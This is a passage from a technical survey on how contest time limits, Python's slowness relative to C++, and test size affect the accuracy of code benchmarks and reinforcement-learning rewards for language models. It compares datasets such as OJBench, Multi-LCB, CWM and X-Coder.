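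Many existing problems probably follow the older defaults. ICPC's *Problem Package Format Specification* still listed the older version as current when the 2023 draft was available, and warned that few systems supported the draft. Kattis' *Changelog* (2025) records a new specification of the multipliers in the September 2025 version, along with the option to state a time limit directly. Two Kattis problems with similar solutions can therefore have quite different amounts of slack, depending on when their setters prepared them.

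### Limits in benchmarks for language models

Benchmark developers have different aims from contest organizers. Some use a time limit to test whether a program is efficient, while others need one only to stop infinite loops from delaying the experiment. Both groups have to run many programs on their own machines, often without the original judge or its full set of tests.

#### A fixed limit

The simplest rule is to give every problem the same limit. Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, ran Python programs written by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 Codeforces problems from CodeContests. They sampled 15 problems for each combination of seven algorithm types and three difficulty levels. Each program ran on at most three tests, with a limit of 5 seconds per test.

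A fixed limit of five seconds is generous for some problems and strict for others, because it is a smaller multiple of the original limit when that limit is longer. In the next table, which shows this effect, 2.4 and 15 seconds are the mean and maximum limits for the Codeforces problems in REFUTE, a benchmark that caps each run at 30 seconds.

| Contest's own limit | k under a fixed 5 s limit | k under a 30 s cap |
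|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 | 30 |
| 2.4 s | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| 5 s | 1 | 6 |
| 15 s | 0.33 | 2 |

If a contest problem has a 15-second limit for C++, a fixed 5-second limit gives Python a third of that time. Setters tend to choose long limits for problems that need a lot of computation, so a fixed limit causes false rejections mainly on those problems. On problems with short limits, it risks slow positives instead, because an inefficient program may get several times as long as the setter intended.

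Jha and Jha, however, used only the public tests in CodeContests, which typically come from the examples in the problem statement and are small enough to read. The time limit was therefore almost irrelevant, because even very inefficient programs can handle such inputs. For example, trying all 3.6 million orderings of ten items, at ten steps each, takes about 1.8 seconds in Python if it runs 50 times slower than C++.

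#### A generous cap

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark in which a model receives one of 324 incorrect Codeforces submissions and has to write code that generates an input on which the submission fails. The benchmark then runs the submission and a correct solution on that input and compares their outputs.

Each of those runs may take up to 30 seconds, at least twice the contest's limit on every problem. The cap suits the task because Sinha and colleagues chose submissions that had failed with a wrong answer and excluded those that had exceeded the time or memory limit, so the benchmark does not need to tell fast programs from slow ones. Only 7 of the submissions are in Python, compared with 317 in C++. The benchmark runs those seven in CPython, even where the contestant had used PyPy, and Sinha and colleagues checked that the change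 did not affect the programs' behavior.

If a benchmark used the same cap to judge new Python solutions, it would produce few false rejections but more slow positives. With n = 100,000, a quadratic algorithm takes 10 billion steps, or 10 seconds in C++ at a billion steps a second. It fails under a 2-second contest limit but passes under a 30-second cap. In Python it would take 500 seconds at a slowdown factor of 50 and fail, but only 20 seconds at a factor of 2 and pass. The cap would therefore still catch quadratic programs that use ordinary Python loops but could miss those that do the work in compiled built-ins.

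#### Limits from reference solutions in each language

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, set a separate limit for each problem in each of five languages: Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. They ran human-written solutions in each language on all the tests and multiplied the slowest solution's longest running time by three. If the slowest C++ solution takes 0.1 seconds and the slowest Python solution takes 4, the limits are 0.3 and 12 seconds. Python's limit is then 40 times the C++ limit on this problem, but it might be only 3 times the C++ limit on another.

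This method follows the theory most closely, because it measures Python's slowdown separately for each problem. It can wrongly reject a good program only if the program takes more than three times as long as the slowest reference. Rua and colleagues found a median spread of 2.12 among correct LeetCode solutions, so a factor of 3 should usually be enough. A program that reads its input slowly could still fail if all the references read theirs quickly.

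A brief delay on a busy machine could also make a good program fail a very short test. If the slowest Python reference solution takes 20 milliseconds, mostly to start the interpreter, the limit is 60 milliseconds. Nogueira and colleagues say they avoid stricter limits partly because they may not fully control the hardware.

The rule is weaker at catching slow algorithms. Nogueira and colleagues took their problems and solutions from CodeNet, an IBM collection of submissions to Aizu and AtCoder. They discarded solutions that failed a test or had unusually complicated control flow, but didn't filter by running time. A single slow solution that the original judge accepted can therefore raise a problem's limit. The limit also tends to be longer for problems with more reference solutions, because it depends on the slowest one.

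The tests are another weakness. Nogueira and colleagues had too few tests for 255 of the 1,651 problems, so they used a language model, Qwen2.5, to write more. The model could not produce some very large inputs because they exceeded its maximum output length. On average, the tests executed 97.1% of the lines in sampled Python solutions, but this doesn't show that they can expose a slow algorithm, since a quadratic program can run every line on an input of ten numbers and finish almost instantly.

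Nogueira and colleagues present the limits as a way to stop infinite loops and extremely slow programs while leaving time for correct ones, not as a test of efficiency. A loose limit is appropriate for that purpose. Some inefficient programs fail anyway, and the paper's analysis of common errors includes brute-force algorithms that do not scale.

#### Using C++ instead

A benchmark can also avoid the problem by requiring C++, the language for which setters chose the contest's limits. *Idea First, Code Later* partly does this by treating its Python results as supplementary. But a model's success in C++ doesn't show how well it writes Python, the language that most users request and most training pipelines use.

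### What a timeout shows about the algorithm

Jha and Jha define a timeout as a sign of "suboptimal asymptotic complexity", meaning that the program's running time grows too fast with the size of the input. Shirafuji and colleagues claim only that a program with an improper algorithm will exceed the limit. Even where that is true, a program with a proper algorithm could exceed it too.

The theory gives the exact condition for the stronger inference. Let c be the number of times longer a program's algorithm takes than the intended one when both are in C++, so that c = 1 for the intended algorithm and c = g for the slow one. In Python the program takes c·s·t, where t is the time of the C++ reference solution. It times out if

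c·s > k·m, or equivalently c > k·m / s.

A timeout proves that c is greater than 1 only if s is no larger than k·m. This inference is valid for every program only when k·m ≥ s_max, which is also the condition for avoiding false rejections. Finishing in time proves that a program has an efficient algorithm only when k·m < g·s_min.

Under a fixed 5-second limit, k·m is 5/t. If slowdown factors run from 2 to 50, a timeout proves that the algorithm is too slow only when the C++ reference takes at most 0.1 seconds on the test. Finishing in time proves that the algorithm is efficient only when the slow algorithm would take more than 2.5 seconds in C++ on that test.

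Any adequate Python program should finish the small public tests in a fraction of a second, so a timeout at 5 seconds is strong evidence that the program is extremely inefficient or caught in an infinite loop. But Jha and Jha break down 314 failures from runs in which the models had to write a plan before the code, and only one was a timeout.

The absence of timeouts is much weaker evidence, because a slow algorithm would hardly ever take 2.5 seconds in C++ on such tests. Jha and Jha nonetheless conclude that the models' main difficulty is algorithmic reasoning, not efficiency. In their limitations, they attribute the near-absence of timeouts partly to light tests, which undercuts the claim about efficiency. Some of the accepted programs may be slow positives. When the models wrote code without a plan, GPT-4o solved 27% of the hard mathematics problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 13%, and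 Jha and Jha attribute GPT-4o's lead to optimized brute force. The lead is only two problems out of 15, but full-size tests might have rejected the brute-force programs.

With full-size tests the position is reversed, and timeouts become ambiguous. In the earlier example of 16 rollouts, 6 use the intended algorithm, 6 use brute force and 4 give wrong answers. If the limit stops all the brute-force programs and half of the efficient ones, 3 of the 9 timeouts are false rejections. If a stronger model writes 12 efficient programs and 2 brute-force ones, and the limit again stops half of the efficient ones, 6 of the 8 timeouts are false rejections. As the model improves, a timeout is less likely to mean that the program used brute force.

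On the problem Wormhole Sort, a Python program timed out even though it used the same approach as a C++ program that passed. Tuning the Python code without changing the approach brought it within the limit. A classifier that treated every timeout as a sign of poor complexity would have marked the algorithm as wrong in the first Python version and right in the tuned one.

A program can time out without being slow. In interactive problems, where programs exchange messages with the judge, one that doesn't send its buffered output can wait forever for a reply. ICPC warns that such a program gets Time Limit Exceeded. This verdict can also hide a wrong answer. In Japan's 2025 regional, a program that timed out on one test and gave a wrong answer on another could receive either verdict, according to the *Judging Notes*. Jha and Jha always record the timeout in such cases because their ranking of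 failures places it above a wrong answer.

A better test of complexity is to let the program finish and compare its running times on two input sizes. When n doubles from 100,000 to 200,000, an O(n log n) program takes about 2.1 times as long and an O(n²) program takes 4 times as long, whatever the language, provided that start-up time is negligible. The slowdown factor cancels in the ratio, so the comparison doesn't need a C++ version or a suitable multiplier. It does need large tests, and it takes more computing time than a time limit, which stops slow programs early.

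## How training datasets and pipelines rescale limits or filter problems

Developers who train models on contest problems set time limits much as benchmark developers do. They keep the contest's limit, replace it with their own, or base one on the running time of a reference solution. Unlike contest organizers, they can also leave a problem out of Python training if its limit doesn't suit the language, or have the model solve it in C++.

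Few developers discuss the mismatch between the languages directly. As an exception, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, warns that tests and timeouts often suit one language, and that tests meant for C++ "may become impossible" for Python programs. Other developers give their time limit in a line or an appendix, and some training reports give none.

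### Keeping the contest's limit

The easiest approach is to copy each problem's limit along with its tests, as *CWM* appears to do. Its problems come from contest websites and typically include time and memory limits. A program that exceeds these limits earns a reward of −1, as does one with a wrong answer, and a correct program earns 1. *CWM* mentions no multiplier for slower languages. If there was none, k = 1, as on Codeforces.

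CWM's developers trained the model on the same problems in several languages. In the first stage, half of the contest tasks required Python and half required C++, and after 14,125 updates they added Rust, Go, Java and JavaScript. If Python programs get the same time limit as C++ programs, the same algorithm could earn 1 in C++ and −1 in Python. But the prompt specifies the language, so all eight rollouts in a group use the same one, and training never compares a Python program directly with a C++ program. If no Python program can meet the limit, all eight get −1 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. False rejections distort learning mainly on problems where some correct Python programs pass and others don't.

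For half of the contest tasks, the model could also write and run its own tests with the standard Python 3.11 interpreter before submitting. It could therefore time a program and speed it up, but this would help only if the prompt included the time limit and the model wrote tests large enough to show that the program was too slow.

A contest limit with no multiplier lets few slow algorithms pass. A program that is too slow in C++ will also be too slow in Python, unless Python runs it faster. A multiplier would let through more programs that are sound, but also more that are slow.

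This reasoning assumes that the dataset includes the contest's own tests. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *X-Coder* that contest sites often provide few tests or none. Developers then have to generate tests, and the contest's time limit may not suit the generated ones. Suppose the contest's largest input has 200,000 items but the dataset's largest has only 20,000. At a billion steps a second, a quadratic C++ program takes 40 seconds on the first and 0.4 seconds on the second, well within a 2-second limit. Smaller tests also make false rejections rarer, because sound Python programs finish sooner.

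Such tests can take little time to run. Chambon and colleagues timed the correct human Python solutions they kept from CodeContests and found that 95% took no more than 0.145 seconds and 99% no more than 0.463 seconds. Nearly all would have passed a 2-second limit even if they had taken four times as long.

However, contest judges had already accepted these programs and rejected slower Python programs for the same problems. The timings therefore probably understate how often a contest limit would stop a correct program written by a model.

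### One limit for every problem

*RefineRL* (2026) describes a method for training small models to correct their own contest solutions. It uses the same limits throughout, 8 seconds and 512 MB of memory. A fixed time limit is generous for some problems and strict for others. Eight seconds is four times a 2-second contest limit but only about half of a 15-second one.

The pipeline enforces the limit with `timeout`, a standard Linux command that counts elapsed time, including time a program spends waiting for a processor. It also assigns isolated processor cores to each execution task, so that correct programs don't time out just because the machine is busy judging others.

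At the slowdown factor of 51 that Rua and colleagues measured, a Python program passes under an 8-second limit if the C++ version takes at most 0.157 seconds. The next table shows how quickly slow programs begin to pass as the limit grows. It gives the largest input on which a program that takes n² steps finishes in time, assuming C++ runs a billion steps a second.

| Time limit | C++ | Python, slowdown factor 2 | Python, slowdown factor 50 |
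|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 44,700 | 31,600 | 6,300 |
| 8 s | 89,400 | 63,200 | 12,600 |
| 10 s | 100,000 | 70,700 | 14,100 |
| 30 s | 173,000 | 122,000 | 24,500 |

Raising the limit from 2 seconds to 8 gives a sound program four times as much time to run, but only doubles the input size that a quadratic program can handle. If the tests include inputs of 200,000 items, every limit in the table still stops every quadratic program. If the largest input has 10,000 items, a quadratic program in ordinary Python loops fails at 2 seconds and passes at 8. A long limit for all problems is therefore a reasonable choice when the tests are large. With small or medium-sized tests, it reduces false rejections but increases slow positives.

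#### Pipelines that give no limit

Wu and colleagues trained X-Coder on problems written entirely by language models, so no contest had set limits for them. The reinforcement-learning stage used about 40,000 of these problems. The prompts for generating them call for "tight constraints" on the input but don't mention a time limit, and the sections on the reward and the judging system don't give one either.

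X-Coder's solutions are in Python, so its developers could have suited both tests and limits to Python from the start. But the way they produced the tests may have favored small inputs. To find the right output for each input, Wu and colleagues ran several Python solutions written by models and took the most common answer. Solutions that don't finish give no answer, so inputs too large for most of the solutions would have left few answers to compare, and perhaps no usable test. Losing those tests would prevent some false rejections, but it would also remove the tests most likely to expose a slow algorithm. Wu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

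In one of the two methods for generating inputs, the model writes a program with CYaRon, a library for producing contest data. CYaRon can produce graphs designed to slow down SPFA, a shortest-path algorithm that is fast on most graphs. Such tests can expose a slow algorithm without being especially large.

X-Coder's reward is 5 times the share of tests passed, with a penalty of −2 for code that is missing or doesn't compile. A program that times out on some tests therefore still gets credit for the tests it passes. Suppose 3 of 8 rollouts pass all 20 tests, 3 time out on the two largest tests but pass the other 18, and 2 fail every test. The rewards are 5, 4.5 and 0. By the GRPO formula, the advantages are about +0.70, +0.45 and −1.72, so training makes the programs that timed out more likely. Under an all-or-nothing reward, their advantage would be −0.77, the same as that of the wrong programs.

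Partial credit gives some reward to a sound program that is wrongly rejected for exceeding the time limit, but it gives the same reward to a brute-force program that passes as many tests. The benefit to the sound program also depends on the other rollouts in its group. If 4 of the 8 rollouts pass every test and the other 4 time out on two tests, the normalized advantages are +1 and −1, the same as under an all-or-nothing reward.

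Zhu, Cai and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 contest problems from open-source collections. *DRIVE* describes in detail how they chose the problems and scheduled the training, but doesn't give a time limit.

Together AI says it has released the dataset, code and training logs for DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on contest problems. According to the documentation for rLLM, the framework used to train it, the reward function runs each program on the tests and returns pass or fail. The time limit affects this reward, because a program that passes with a 10-second limit can fail the same tests with a 2-second limit. The documentation doesn't give the limit, so anyone repeating the training would have to look for it in the code.

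### Timing a reference solution

In their experiments on partial credit, Li and colleagues set a separate limit for each problem. If r is the running time of the canonical solution, meaning the dataset's own reference solution, the limit in seconds is

L = min(30, max(10, 3r)).

The limit is three times the canonical solution's running time, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30. Problems without a canonical solution get 10 seconds. Li and colleagues say the rule is meant to avoid both stopping correct but slow programs too early and waiting too long for programs that may never finish.

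| Reference solution | Three times that | Limit | Times slower than the reference a program may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.088 s | 0.26 s | 10 s | 114 |
| 0.8 s | 2.4 s | 10 s | 12.5 |
| 5 s | 15 s | 15 s | 3 |
| 12 s | 36 s | 30 s | 2.5 |
| 25 s | 75 s | 30 s | 1.2 |

The limit is three times the reference's running time only when the reference takes between 3.3 and 10 seconds. For faster references, the 10-second minimum applies, so a program can be many times slower than the reference and still pass. For slower ones, the 30-second maximum applies and the margin shrinks, and a reference that takes more than 30 seconds fails its own limit.

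The 10-second minimum probably applies to nearly every problem. The limit starts to rise only when the reference solution takes more than 3.3 seconds, and 99% of correct solutions in Chambon and colleagues' data took less than half a second. The comparison is only suggestive, because Li and colleagues used different problems, 2,641 from a LeetCode collection and 880 from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, and their reference solutions may have run at different speeds.

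The 10-second minimum in Li and colleagues' formula is much looser than contest practice. For a reference that takes 0.8 seconds, Kattis' 2023 default gives a limit of 2 seconds. The formula also lacks Kattis' check against slow programs, so the limit may not separate fast algorithms from slow ones. It reduces false rejections but can leave many slow positives, especially when the reference is fast.

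Even so, the limit stopped some inefficient programs. One problem requires computing, for each entry in a grid of integers, the product of all the other entries modulo 12,345. A model's program relied on dividing very large integers, which gets slower as the numbers get longer, and it passed 84% of the tests before timing out. The program received a high reward under partial credit but would have received none under an all-or-nothing scheme.

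A tighter limit would not always separate programs better. When Rua and colleagues looked for LeetCode problems on which accepted Python solutions differed measurably in speed, only 886 of 1,973 candidates met their requirements. On the lighter problems, accepted solutions often differed by less than the measurement noise, so lowering the limit on such a problem would reject programs almost at random.

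The maximum of 30 seconds limits how long training waits for programs that don't finish. Each of Li and colleagues' updates used only programs from the current version of the model, so it couldn't begin until the judge had finished. If at least one program in each of the 768 updates looped forever, waiting for it would add about 2.1 hours to a training run with a 10-second limit and 6.4 hours with a 30-second limit. These figures assume that the judge runs all the programs at once, and the delay would be longer with fewer processors.

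#### If the reference is in C++

Li and colleagues trained only on Python tasks, so their canonical solutions were presumably in Python. Many contest datasets have more C++ solutions than Python ones, so a developer might time a C++ reference instead. The next table compares timing a Python reference with timing a C++ one, for a sound Python program that takes 51 times as long as the C++ reference. It assumes that the Python reference takes as long as that program.

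| C++ time | Python time | Limit from Python reference | Result | Limit from C++ reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 1.0 s | 10 s | Passes | 10 s | Passes |
| 0.1 s | 5.1 s | 15.3 s | Passes | 10 s | Passes |
| 0.3 s | 15.3 s | 30 s | Passes | 10 s | Fails |
| 0.8 s | 40.8 s | 30 s | Fails | 10 s | Fails |

With a C++ reference solution, the factor of 3 no longer helps the Python program. The limit rises above 10 seconds only when the C++ solution takes more than 3.3 seconds, and by then the Python program needs about 170. The Python program passes only if the C++ solution takes less than about 0.2 seconds, the same as under a fixed 10-second limit.

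A time limit based on a Python reference solution accounts for how much slower Python is on each problem, up to the maximum limit. When the C++ reference takes 0.8 seconds, even the Python reference exceeds that maximum and fails. The developer then has to raise the maximum, shrink the tests, or drop the problem from Python training.

A time limit based on a Python reference depends on how efficiently the reference is written. If the reference reads its input as slowly as the slower program in USACO Guide's test, the limit can be up to eight times as long as it needs to be. If the reference is unusually well optimized, ordinary programs with the same algorithm may fail, unless the 10-second minimum gives them enough time.

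### Removing problems from Python training

Reflection AI had Beam solve contest problems in both Python and C++. For problems whose tests might be too demanding for Python, the company generated Python reference solutions and timed them. If a reference solution's running time was "out-of-distribution", or far outside the usual range, the company did not give Beam that problem in Python. Every problem was available in C++, and 70% were also available in Python. The pipeline picked a language at random each time a problem came up in training.

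This filter removes the problems on which programs are most likely to be rejected just for being written in Python. The report doesn't define the cutoff for an unusual running time or give the time limits, so it isn't clear how much spare time the remaining Python programs had. An unusual running time also doesn't necessarily exceed the limit. A reference that takes 9 seconds would pass under a 15-second limit, while one that takes 3 seconds might look normal beside other problems and still fail under a 2-second limit.

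The result also depends on which single program the filter times. On Wormhole Sort, a filter that timed the first of USACO Guide's Python solutions would have dropped a problem that Python can solve easily. A filter that timed the fastest one would have kept the problem, but programs like the first would still have been wrongly rejected. Timing several reference programs would reduce the risk of relying on one.

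The filter does little to reduce slow positives, because it removes problems whose intended algorithm is too slow in Python, whether or not a brute-force program passes. A problem with tiny tests has a fast reference solution and stays in the training set, even if slow algorithms also pass.

#### Filters that ignore the language

Some datasets require each problem to have at least one correct solution. *CodeContests+* (2025), a version of CodeContests with new tests, removed problems with no correct submission, along with interactive problems, problems that need images and several other kinds. This reduced the total by 14%, from 13,610 problems to 11,690. The paper doesn't break down the removals by reason. *CodeContests-O* (2026), another version with new tests, also excludes problems without a verified reference solution, because it needs one to check the tests.

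Neither paper requires the solution to be in Python, so a problem that people have solved only in C++ can remain. These filters remove problems that may be impossible or broken, but Python programs can still exceed time limits set for C++. Both papers also exclude interactive problems, which removes the timeouts that occur when a program waits forever for the judge's reply.

A developer could go further and drop every problem for which no known Python solution passes. But those solutions may fail because the tests are wrong, not because the time limit is too tight. Chambon and colleagues cite a finding from *CodeContests+* that more than 4,000 problems in the original dataset reject nearly all correct submissions. Removing these problems is sensible, but counting them as too slow for Python would greatly exaggerate the effect of the time limit. To separate the two causes, a developer could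 check whether a C++ solution passes the same tests. If it does and the Python solution times out, the language is the likely reason.

#### Which problems disappear

A filter based on Python running times removes the problems on which C++ itself uses much of the limit, rather than a random selection. If the limit is 2 seconds and the best available Python solution takes 20 times as long as the C++ solution, the problem passes the filter only if the C++ solution takes no more than 0.1 seconds.

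Some of these problems need a lot of computation. Others have a tight limit because the setter wanted to rule out a slightly slower algorithm, for example to accept O(n log n) solutions and reject O(n√n) ones. The problems left in Python training will tend to have a wide gap in speed between good and bad algorithms. A model can solve many of them by avoiding obvious brute force, so it gets less practice in Python at choosing between algorithms of similar speed or at writing efficient code.

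The filter can also distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a model is equally good at both languages and solves 60% of the problems that suit Python and 30% of the rest. If 70% of the problems suit Python, the model's solve rate is 60% in Python but 51% in C++, because the C++ set also includes the harder problems. A fair comparison would use only the problems available in both languages.

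If Beam's pipeline chose evenly between the two languages whenever both were available, about 35% of the attempts were in Python and 65% in C++. Nearly half of the C++ attempts would then have been on problems that Beam never attempted in Python. Reflection AI reports that the share of problems the model reliably solved rose from about 10% to about 70% during training, but doesn't give separate figures for each language.

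#### Filters based on the model's success

A pipeline can also remove problems whose time limits are too tight for Python without checking a reference solution. The second stage of CWM's training used only contest problems with a solve rate between 0.1 and 0.7, because a model learns little from problems it nearly always solves or fails. Wrong verdicts can move a problem outside this range. Suppose that 30% of a model's programs for a problem are sound, so the filter would keep the problem if the verdicts were accurate. If the time limit stops four in five of the sound programs, the solve rate drops to 6% and the filter removes the problem as too hard. If the limit is loose and another 50% of the programs pass by brute force, the rate rises to 80% and the filter removes the problem as too easy.

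For a model trained in several languages, the filter's effect also depends on whether the developer calculates one solve rate per problem or a separate rate for each language. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time in C++ and never in Python, an equal mix of the two gives 30%. The problem passes the filter, and the model keeps making Python attempts that can't succeed. Separate rates would remove the problem from the Python training set and keep it in the C++ one. *CWM* doesn't specify which method its developers used.

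In the final stage of DRIVE, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues started with 175 problems and narrowed the set to the 72, then 50, then 25 that the model failed most often. If a time limit rejects four in five correct programs, a problem that the model solves half the time appears to have a solve rate of 10%. Selecting by difficulty could therefore favor problems with unsuitable limits, and the pipeline would use many rollouts on them.

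Nothing in the paper shows that this happened. In one of its smaller experiments, the model trained on four problems, and its accuracy rose to about 80% on two of them within 60 steps but stayed at 12.5% on another. That problem may simply have been hard. Counting the timeouts and wrong answers among the failures would help show whether the time limit was partly responsible.

### Training in C++

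A developer that trains in C++ can keep problems that Python is too slow for, and can use the contest time limits with the language that the setters had in mind. Reflection AI trained in C++ on the 30% of problems that it excluded from Python. C++ accounted for half of CWM's contest tasks in the first stage, and for about a third in the second if the developers sampled evenly among the languages in each environment.

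Switching to C++ removes false rejections caused by Python's slowness, but it can increase slow positives if the tests are smaller than the contest's. With an input of 20,000 items, a quadratic C++ program takes 0.4 seconds and passes under a 2-second limit. The same algorithm in ordinary Python loops, with a slowdown factor of 50, takes 20 seconds and fails even under a 10-second limit. Python's slowness can therefore help a judge catch brute-force algorithms on medium-sized tests. A developer who switches to C++ needs larger tests or a shorter time limit to catch the same algorithms.

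Chambon and colleagues chose Python for a different reason: they wanted to reward programs for running faster, not just for meeting a limit. They argue that in C++, compiler optimizations, the arrangement of data in memory and hand-tuned details can dominate the measurements. They regarded Python, with its noisier timings and greater overhead, as a more demanding test of their method. The low-level details of C++ matter less when a program only has to finish within a limit, unless its running time is close to that limit.

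A model trained only in C++ would get no practice in the habits that make Python programs fast, such as reading the whole input at once or using compiled built-ins for heavy computation. Reflection AI and CWM's developers avoided this by training their models in both languages. These models can learn an algorithm from a C++ version of a problem and Python habits from other problems, but this helps on the excluded problems only if skills learned in one language carry over to the other.

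## The same models tested in Python and in C++

One way to look for the effect of time limits is to have a model solve the same problems in Python and C++ and compare the scores. If the limit is too short for Python, the model should score higher in C++.

However, a model may also simply write one language better than the other. Suppose that a share p of a model's C++ programs are sound, with right answers and an adequate algorithm, and that a share q of its Python programs are. If the time limit falsely rejects a share f of the sound Python programs, and no slow positives get through, the C++ score is p and the Python score is q(1 − f). The gap is then

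p − q(1 − f) = (p − q) + f·q.

p − q is the difference in fluency between the languages, and f·q is the effect of the time limit. The two scores aren't enough to determine p, q and f. A model that scores 50% in C++ and 40% in Python might be equally fluent in both and lose a fifth of its sound Python programs to the limit, or it might lose none and write sound programs less often in Python. If it scores 50% in both, the limit could still be rejecting a fifth of its sound Python programs, provided that 62.5% of all its Python programs are sound.

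Slow positives complicate this further, because brute-force programs that pass only in C++ raise the C++ score.

### Hard contest problems

The largest leads for C++ over Python are on OJBench, which has 232 problems from China's National Olympiad in Informatics and ICPC contests. Wang and colleagues had 37 models write eight programs per problem in each language. They don't give the Python time limit or say whether it differed from the C++ limit.

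| Model | Python pass@1 | C++ pass@1 | C++ lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.3% | 46.1% | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 31.8% | 40.3% | 8.5 |
| o1 | 26.5% | 33.2% | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 44.3% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 26.0% | 26.1% | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.0% | 26.0% | about 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 18.3% | 14.7% | −3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.8% | 10.4% | −7.4 |
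| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.9% | 1.0% | −8.0 |

Of the 20 reasoning models Wang and colleagues tested, 9 did better in C++ than in Python. They conclude that most reasoning models do better in C++, and they attribute this to the language's speed. "Most" is accurate only if the six small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output are excluded, which leaves 9 of 14. Those six do far better in Python, which the paper attributes to their training data. The two OlympicCoder models, trained on C++ solutions to contest problems, score about the same in both languages.

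If o4-mini were equally good at both languages, the time limit would have to reject about 28% of its otherwise correct Python programs to produce the gap between its C++ and Python scores. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 12%. Even when one success in eight tries is enough, o4-mini solves 61.2% of the problems in C++ and 48.7% in Python, a difference of 29 problems. Occasional coding slips should matter less over eight tries, so the gap seems to come more from problems that the model can rarely or never solve in Python. A time limit that no ordinary Python program can meet would have that effect.

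But the greater speed of C++ can't be the only cause. In Python, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 score almost the same, and they solve nearly equal shares of the easy, medium and hard problems, but o1 gains 6.8 points from switching to C++ and DeepSeek-R1 gains nothing. Either o1 is relatively better at C++, or its Python programs are slower than DeepSeek-R1's.

Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 4.2% in Python and 15.4% in C++. It solves only 20% of the easy problems in Python, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves 48%. With reasoning, its Python score rises to 18.3% and its C++ score falls slightly. A time limit is unlikely to explain such a low score on easy Python problems. The cause may be something simple, such as the format in which the model returned its code.

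*Idea First, Code Later* reports a more uniform result. Its 83 problems come from four regional ICPC contests and three midterm contests at the National University of Singapore, with the official tests. The researchers tested some of their 19 models in both Python and C++, with one program per problem. Nearly all of these models did better in C++ in each of three settings: with no help, with the model's own explanation of the solution, and with an expert's explanation.

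The expert's explanation, called an editorial, makes this design more informative than a plain comparison because it gives the model the algorithm. It raises the average C++ score of all 19 models from 23.2% to 37.7%. C++ stays ahead even with the editorial, so the gap probably doesn't come mainly from models choosing worse algorithms in Python. The remaining explanations are coding skill and running time. *Idea First, Code Later* attributes the gap to timeouts, but its detailed breakdown of failures covers the C++ programs, so readers can't check how often the Python programs timed out. The test has only 83 problems, so each one changes a score by 1.2 points.

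### Models that do as well or better in Python

Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft with 14 billion parameters, did no better in C++ than in Python. In *Code Generation with Small Language Models*, Souza, Gheyi and colleagues (2025) gave it 280 Codeforces problems, 20 at each difficulty rating from 800 to 2100, and three attempts per problem in each language. They submitted the programs to Codeforces, which ran its own tests and gave Python no extra time.

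| | Python | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on one attempt (pass@1) | 48.3% | 47.7% |
| Solved within three attempts (pass@3) | 63.6% | 61.1% |
| Problems solved within three attempts | 178 | 171 |
| Problems solved only in this language | 35 | 28 |

The small Python lead could easily be due to chance. If each of the 63 problems solved in only one language had been equally likely to be solved in Python or in C++, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 28 would occur about 45% of the time. But the result does rule out a large net penalty for using Python under C++ limits, for this model on these problems.

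The two languages seem to suit different problems. One attempt in each language solved 63.6% of the problems, compared with 58.8% for two attempts in Python and 57.3% for two in C++. Of the 28 problems that Phi-4 solved only in C++, 25 had ratings above 1500. Harder problems tend to require more computation, so a time limit would probably hurt Python most on those. An overall score that includes many easy problems can hide this effect.

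*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested fluency more broadly by converting LiveCodeBench, a widely used Python benchmark built from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces problems, to work in 12 languages. Every language had the same limit of 6 seconds per test. On problems from February to May 2025, 17 of the 24 model configurations scored higher in Python than in C++, averaged over ten runs.

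The differences were often small, but some were very large. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 64.4% in Python, 44.2% in C++ and 2.8% in Rust. Rust programs run about as fast as C++ ones, so the time limit can't explain the low Rust score. The five configurations that scored highest in C++ scored 1.2 to 2.1 points lower in Python. Each difference is about as large as the variation between runs, although all five are in the same direction.

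A 6-second limit is probably loose for most of these problems. Rua and colleagues measured a slowdown factor of 51, at which a Python program finishes in time if the C++ version takes no more than 0.12 seconds, and Wang and colleagues describe most LiveCodeBench problems as interview-level. Multi-LCB's scores are therefore closer to a measure of fluency alone, and a useful baseline for OJBench. The next table gives the C++ score as a percentage of the Python score for the five reasoning models that appear in the main results of both studies.

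| Model | Multi-LCB | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 101% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 56% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 39% | 41% |

The percentages should be clearly higher in the right-hand column if OJBench's time limits were stopping many of these models' otherwise correct Python programs. Four are only 1 to 5 points higher, and one is 12 points lower, so fluency seems to account for nearly all of the difference between the languages for these five models.

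This doesn't settle the question for stronger models. Even the best of the five solved only 35% of OJBench's medium problems and 4% of its hard ones in Python, so most of the problems it solved were ones where the time limit may leave plenty of slack. Multi-LCB did not test the models with the largest C++ leads, which are from OpenAI and Google. The closest substitute it tested is OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 71.1% in Python and 72.3% in C++. If o4-mini is also about equally good in both languages, much of its 12.8-point C++ lead on OJBench comes from running time, but this is a guess based on a different model.

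### When Python gets more time

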